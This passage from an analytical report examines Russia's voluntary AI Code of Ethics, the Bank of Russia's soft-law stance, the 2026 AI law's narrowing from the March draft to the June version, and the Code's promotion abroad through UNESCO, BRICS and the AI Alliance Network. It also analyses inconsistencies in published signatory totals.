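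Others in Russia think even ethics codes go too far. The Nezavisimaya gazeta editorial argued that ethics is too subjective a basis for restricting science and that Russia could fall behind. It cited the late 1940s, when Soviet ideologists attacked genetics and cybernetics. This is a poor comparison for the Code, which no state body enforces and which encourages investment in AI.

### The Bank of Russia's soft approach

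The Bank of Russia, the central bank, which supervises Sberbank, also supports soft law. In July 2025 it sent financial firms an information letter with its own code of ethics for developing and using AI, according to Ilya Pashchenko's law-journal article *Законопроект об искусственном интеллекте* (2026). That November it asked for comments on *Применение искусственного интеллекта на финансовом рынке* (2025), a report on the conditions for further use of AI in finance. A bank probably takes a code from its supervisor more seriously than one from an industry association, because the supervisor has other powers over it.

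Elvira Nabiullina, the governor of Russia's central bank, told a banking congress in May 2026 that overregulation was the main risk with AI at the time, according to Interfax's *CBR, banks see excessive regulation as main risk for AI development* (2026). She wanted the law to define basic concepts and encourage Russian models, but thought detailed restrictions would bring everything "to a standstill". Andrei Kostin, head of the state bank VTB, asked for "maximally liberal legislation" because Russia lagged far behind the United States and China. Vladimir Verkhoshinsky of Alfa Bank saw no need to regulate yet. All three were responding to a bill that would have done much more than define concepts.

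### The 2026 AI law

On 18 March 2026 the Ministry of Digital Development published a draft law on the state regulation of AI. Pashchenko calls it the first that a federal ministry had officially published. The law firm KKMP summarised it in *Минцифры представило законопроект о регулировании искусственного интеллекта в России* (2026). The draft would have turned several of the Code's recommendations into duties. Companies would have had to tell people when an autonomous decision affected their rights. People could have refused to deal with AI and asked for another way to get the service, in cases that the government was to specify. Operators would have had to test their systems for illegal uses, record incidents and immediately suspend any system that threatened life or health.

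The draft also addressed how a hospital and a software developer should divide the blame for a misread scan, which the Code leaves open. A hospital that had paid compensation could have recovered the money from the developer. It would have had to prove that the harm came only from a defect present when it received the software, and that it could not have found the defect with reasonable care.

Pashchenko welcomed the public discussion but criticised the draft as vague. The draft announced a risk-based approach without clearly separating the rules for more and less dangerous systems, and it left safety requirements and assessment procedures to later regulations. A statute can therefore have some of the same faults as an ethics code.

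Large companies and business associations objected for other reasons, warning that the draft would create serious risks for firms and the public if it passed unchanged, according to Meduza's *Russian businesses warn AI regulation bill would raise costs and restrict access* (2026). More than 150 experts commented on the draft, including representatives of the oil company Rosneft, the mobile operator MegaFon and the Chamber of Commerce and Industry.

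By June the government had cut the bill to 13 articles, as reported in www1.ru's *AI Law "Lost its Teeth"*. The changes were large:

| Subject | March draft | June version |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | AI developers, operators, service owners and users in general | Large foundation models with more than a billion parameters |
| Labelling of AI-made content | Compulsory | Services must let users add a label |
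| Liability for harm | Divided according to fault | Left to later regulations |
| Training on protected works | Allowed if the copy was lawful or the work public | Left to later regulations |
| Start | 1 September 2027 | 1 September 2026, with some parts from 1 March 2027 |

The remaining provisions mainly supported Russian AI. The bill favoured two categories of model. A Russian company must build a "sovereign" model entirely by itself, while a "national" model may include open-source components. Only models in these categories could receive state support or run on critical infrastructure. The title also changed, from "state regulation" in the March draft to "support for the development" of AI in the law that parliament passed, as CNews (2026) reported in *Как в России будут регулировать искусственный интеллект для поддержки духовно-нравственных ценностей*.

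The size threshold is a poor measure of risk. A program that scores loan applicants or reads medical scans may have far fewer than a billion parameters and can still seriously harm someone if it makes a mistake. The new law does not cover such systems, so they remain subject to other statutes and voluntary codes.

The State Duma's council circulated the bill on 25 June. Deputies approved it in first reading on 7 July and passed it in the second and third readings the next day, according to the Duma's *Принят закон о развитии технологий искусственного интеллекта в России* (2026). The speaker, Vyacheslav Volodin, called it a framework law. He said the government would now write the detailed regulations and the Duma would have to return to the main provisions before the end of the year.

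The law then needed the Federation Council's approval and the President's signature. Izvestia (2026) reported in *Госдума приняла закон о регулировании ИИ-технологий* that, if it received both, it would take effect in September, with some provisions following on 1 March 2027. In the June version, the later date applied to developers' obligations. On that timetable, those obligations were not yet in force in December 2026.

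Neznamov does not appear to have commented publicly on the March draft or the final law. The result is close to what he argued for in 2025, since Russia still has no general act on the European model. But it postpones the question of liability, which he treats in his article as a long-standing gap. Neznamov and colleagues recount that the President asked the government as early as December 2021 to work on identifying who is responsible when AI causes harm.

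## How has Neznamov promoted the Code abroad, and who has joined?

In November 2020 Neznamov became chairman of a group running global consultations for the Council of Europe's Ad Hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence, ICT.Moscow reported. This was his first known international post in AI policy. The Council is a human rights organisation, separate from the EU, and Russia was then a member. The group was to consult governments, scientists and businesses until the end of 2021 on how Europe should regulate AI. ICT.Moscow published its report as the work began, so it doesn't cover the results.

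The Council of Europe expelled Russia in March 2022 over the invasion of Ukraine. It then negotiated a binding convention on AI without Russia and opened it for signature in September 2024. By then Neznamov was promoting the non-binding Code mainly to organisations outside Europe and North America.

### UNESCO and the former Soviet states

Russia still belonged to UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, whose 193 member states adopted a voluntary Recommendation on the Ethics of AI in November 2021, a month after the first organisations signed the Code. *Conference Results on "National Experience in Implementing the UNESCO Recommendation"* (Pankova, 2023) summarises the speeches at a conference MGIMO held on the Recommendation in October 2023. Neznamov told the audience that ethics had become almost the dominant way of regulating AI in Russia. He also said that Russia and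 China had made it clear in 2021 that they had their own national frameworks, which UNESCO should take into account.

Russian officials there made larger claims. Tatyana Dovgalenko of the national UNESCO commission said that Russia had used the Code to start implementing the Recommendation before UNESCO adopted it. S. A. Zakharova, from the presidential office for communications technology, called the Code an important contribution to the Recommendation. Dovgalenko's version fits the dates better, because UNESCO had already spent two years on its text when the Code appeared. The Russian drafters therefore had more opportunity to borrow from UNESCO than UNESCO had to borrow from them.

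One session dealt with the Eurasian Economic Union, Russia's trade bloc with four other former Soviet states. The programme, MGIMO's *National experience in implementation of the UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics* (2023), lists speakers from Belarus and Kyrgyzstan, and from Uzbekistan, which is outside the bloc. Neznamov said that some countries wanted their own initiatives and that Russia had helped Uzbekistan with one. AI Alliance Russia lists a presentation of the Code to Uzbekistan's AI advisory council in October 2022 and a memorandum on AI ethics signed in Tehran.

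Work of this kind could matter more than signatures, because a government that copies part of the Code can apply it to every company in the country. But Neznamov did not say what, if anything, Uzbekistan had taken from Russia.

### A version without Russian law

The 2021 text was hard to promote abroad because AI Alliance Russia had written it for the domestic market. Signatories had to obey Russian law, and its stated legal basis included Russia's constitution and National Security Strategy. Developers were to take "national priorities" into account, help build a national school of AI development and attract Russian investors.

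The international version keeps the same six groups of principles but omits most of the references to Russia. Signatories must obey their own national law, and the legal basis is that law plus international treaties. The school of AI development is now "international", the investors can come from anywhere, and the national priorities are gone. The Code is also no longer limited to systems that operate in Russia or affect people there.

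This makes joining much easier. A Ugandan university can sign without promising to obey Russian law or serve Russian priorities, and it takes on few new duties.

It also weakens the common standard, because the Code's firmest duties are mostly legal ones. Under clause 2.6, on personal data, a Lisbon law school that signs the Code promises to follow the EU's data protection rules, while a company in a country with weak rules promises much less. The Code's scope also varies by country, because it covers only what national law and international rules leave unregulated. All signatories share mainly the Code's softer recommendations.

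A worldwide code could hardly impose one country's law on everyone, and UNESCO's Recommendation is also voluntary. In 2023, however, UNESCO published a method for assessing how ready a country is to apply the Recommendation, and a tool that buyers can use to check AI systems against it. The Commission does not seem to have published anything comparable for foreign signatories. Foreign signatories also have no seat on the Commission, as every member listed in April 2026 worked for a Russian organisation.

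Foreign signatories have a separate International Expert Council, with 40 members from 23 countries. A Saudi consultant and a Russian academic head it jointly, and Neznamov is a member. One of its priorities is a document on how different cultures interpret universal ethical principles. Such a document may be useful, but it would be closer to a record of differences than to a common standard.

### BRICS and the AI Alliance Network

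Some of the Code's supporters say openly that they want export markets. AI Alliance's *TechCongress hosts mass signing of AI code of ethics* (2024) describes a September 2024 event at which Valentin Makarov, president of the software association RUSSOFT, argued that Russian companies could not become leaders in AI by selling only to the relatively small Russian market. He said they needed partnerships and matching systems of standards and regulation with the BRICS countries, a group of large emerging economies that includes Brazil, India and China. He presented RUSSOFT's decision to join the Code as proof that the industry was ready for this.

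The AI Alliance Network, a grouping of national AI associations and universities, was launched three months later at AI Journey in Moscow. According to TASS, Putin congratulated the founders, and the chair of the Alliance's supervisory board said cooperation would help countries agree on common principles of AI regulation and ethics. Neznamov is the Network's secretary general. Its profile on a UN industrial development site, UNIDO's *AI Alliance Network*, describes it as an "informal voluntary network" for sharing information and expertise, so it has no more power to enforce rules than the Commission.

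The Network added 11 members in November 2025, bringing it to 28 organisations from 21 countries, according to The Jakarta Post's *The second AI Alliance Network meeting highlights major wins, signals broader expansion* (2025). Joining the Network is separate from signing the Code, so these 28 do not belong in the Code's totals. At the same meeting the Network released AI Horizons, a study of the future of AI by scientists from several countries. A participant quoted in Arab News' *AI Alliance Network expands to shape a shared AI future* complained that Western academics had set the research agenda and left many nations behind.

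Much of the English-language coverage looks like publicity. Gulf News' *AI Alliance Network expands globally with launch of landmark report* (2025) is labelled "partner content", and the Jakarta Post's pictures came from AI Journey. These articles are good enough for dates and membership figures but are poor evidence of how outsiders regard the Network.

### Who has signed from abroad

The first large group of foreign signatories joined at the Russia-Africa forum in July 2023. AI Alliance's *At the Russia-Africa forum, 15 foreign companies joined the Artificial Intelligence Code* (2023) reports that they came from ten African countries, Cyprus and Israel. At least one of the 15, Ladies in the Frontline, seems to have been a foundation rather than a company.

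In June 2025, a larger group of 33 organisations from 22 countries signed the Code at the Global Digital Forum in Nizhny Novgorod. In AI Alliance's *AI Code of Ethics expands international recognition* (2025), Neznamov said that the "massive accession of new countries" confirmed "the global demand for ethical standards in AI". But the signatories were organisations, an average of 1.5 per country, and no country had itself acceded.

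The AI Alliance published a list of foreign signatories that month. It has 84 numbered entries, but four names appear twice, which leaves 80 organisations from nearly 40 countries. Sorting them by type is approximate, since many offer little information beyond their names.

| Type | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 36 | Soft Azure (Nigeria), Engage AI (Malaysia) |
| Universities and research institutes | 16 | Kampala International University, Ethiopian Artificial Intelligence Institute |
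| Charities, foundations and civic groups | 12 | Nuru Trust Network (Kenya), Digital India Foundation |
| Associations and trade bodies | 10 | Serbian Artificial Intelligence Association, Chilean robotics association |
| Ministries and other public bodies | 3 | Havana Science and Technology Park |
| Unclear | 3 | CODE 13 |

The only ministry on the list is apparently Syria's. The list includes none of the world's leading AI developers and no signatories from China or the United States. China's absence is more awkward, given Makarov's hopes for BRICS and Neznamov's remark about the two countries' national frameworks.

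Several signatories already had ties to Russia. Eleven are Belarusian, including Sber Bank, Sberbank's subsidiary there. Others include the Ghana-Russia Center for Commerce and Relations and the Moroccan committee for the World Youth Festival, which Russia hosts. The University of Lisbon School of Law is a more surprising signatory. Its representative on the expert council is an associate member of a research institute at the school, so it is hard to tell how far the school as a whole is involved.

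Some foreign signatories have no obvious connection with AI, such as an events management company and an association of electric vehicle drivers. In Russia, the Volgograd regional puppet theatre has signed. The Code also addresses customers, and a puppet theatre can buy AI software, so the signatory count includes organisations that don't develop AI.

### Why the totals disagree

The published totals look inconsistent, though most of the conflicts have an explanation.

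| Date | All signatories | Foreign signatories |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Almost 200 | 15 from 12 countries |
| October 2023 | More than 250 | 19 from 16 countries |
| May 2024 | Over 370 | 27 from 20 countries |
| July 2024 | More than 380 | No separate figure |
| September 2024 | 820 | 27 from 20 countries |
| Early June 2025 | Over 900 | More than 50 |
| After the June 2025 signing | More than 900 | Over 80 |
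| April 2026 | 1,294 | No separate figure |

The October 2023 figures are from Zakharova; Neznamov told the same conference that there were more than 20 foreign signatories. His July 2024 report to the ethics officers, published by the AI Alliance, mentioned "21 jurisdictions". Two months earlier, the AI Alliance's *AEF 2024* (2024) had counted 20 foreign countries, which matches his figure if Russia is the twenty-first jurisdiction.

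The total then more than doubled in under two months, because 423 organisations joined on 18 September 2024. Most of them seem to have joined as "associate" signatories through two associations, RUSSOFT and a body representing AI laboratories. Associates declare support for the Code but take no part in the system of ethics officers or the Commission's work. Several hundred signatories are therefore exempt from the Code's main practical requirement. It is also unclear whether each member company decided for itself to join. DataGuidance's *Russia* (2024) repeated the figures of 423 and 820 but took them from a Russian government AI centre, so it does not independently confirm them.

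The published lists are much shorter than the announced totals. In November 2024 the Alliance's Russian list had 325 entries and its foreign list had 42, making 367 in all, less than half of the 820 announced in September. Most of the gap is due to associations, which are each listed once however many members they have. By October 2025 the Russian list had grown to 453 entries, including a few repeated names.

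The foreign figures of 50 and 80 were both roughly right when they appeared. Global Digital Forum gave "more than 50" before the June 2025 ceremony, and the Alliance gave "over 80" after it. The foreign list for April 2025 had 51 entries, and adding the 33 newcomers makes 84. But four names are repeated, so the true total was 80, and there may have been as few as 29 newcomers.

The figure of 27 is less reliable. AI Alliance's *New participants join AI Code of Ethics at AI Ethics Forum* (2024) reported that eight foreign participants had just signed. It still gave the total as 27 from 20 countries, the same as in May, probably because someone had copied an old paragraph.

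The rise to 1,294 is harder to check because the Alliance's website gives the total without separating full signatories from associates, or Russian organisations from foreign ones. Three more associations joined at a ceremony in September 2025, where the Alliance counted 73 new organisations. Associate members may account for much of the remaining increase.

### Demand, markets and influence

The signings only weakly support the Alliance's claim that they show the world wants shared ethical standards for AI. Signing requires very little, and an organisation may join to make contacts in Russia or to appear alongside better-known names. It would be much stronger evidence if a foreign buyer wrote the Code's rules into a contract or rejected a product for breaking them.

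A commercial motive is easier to establish, because the promoters state it themselves. In June 2025, the Alliance announced that the new signatures strengthened the position of Russia and its partners in the global technology market. This motive gives the Alliance a reason to count signatories generously, but it doesn't discredit the principles, since companies everywhere want their own standards to spread.

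The Code can also be seen as a means of political influence. Pankova describes UNESCO's work on AI this way, arguing that the United States rejoined the agency in 2023 because Chinese activity there was reducing American influence over AI rules. Papyshev and Yarime found that Russian policy aimed to shield technology companies from sanctions, which also supports this view, although their interviews were about domestic policy. If influence is the aim, the results so far are modest, since most foreign signatories are small organisations with little say over their countries' laws.

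A harsher suspicion is that the Code gives ethical cover to censored AI models. Its text allows for this, because signatories must obey national law and the Code does not specifically protect freedom of expression. A Russian speaker at the 2023 conference named that freedom among those that UNESCO's Recommendation supports. A chatbot that refused political questions because the law required it would comply with clause 1.3. Clause 6.1 encourages but does not oblige its developer to tell users about the system's limitations. None of this is evidence that anyone wrote or signed the Code for that purpose.

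Governments that want common rules now have another forum. In July 2026 Russia was one of 29 founding members of the World AI Cooperation Organisation, an intergovernmental body promoted by China, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). Its members, which as states can change their own laws, also include Belarus, Serbia, Cuba and Brazil, all home to signatories of the Code.
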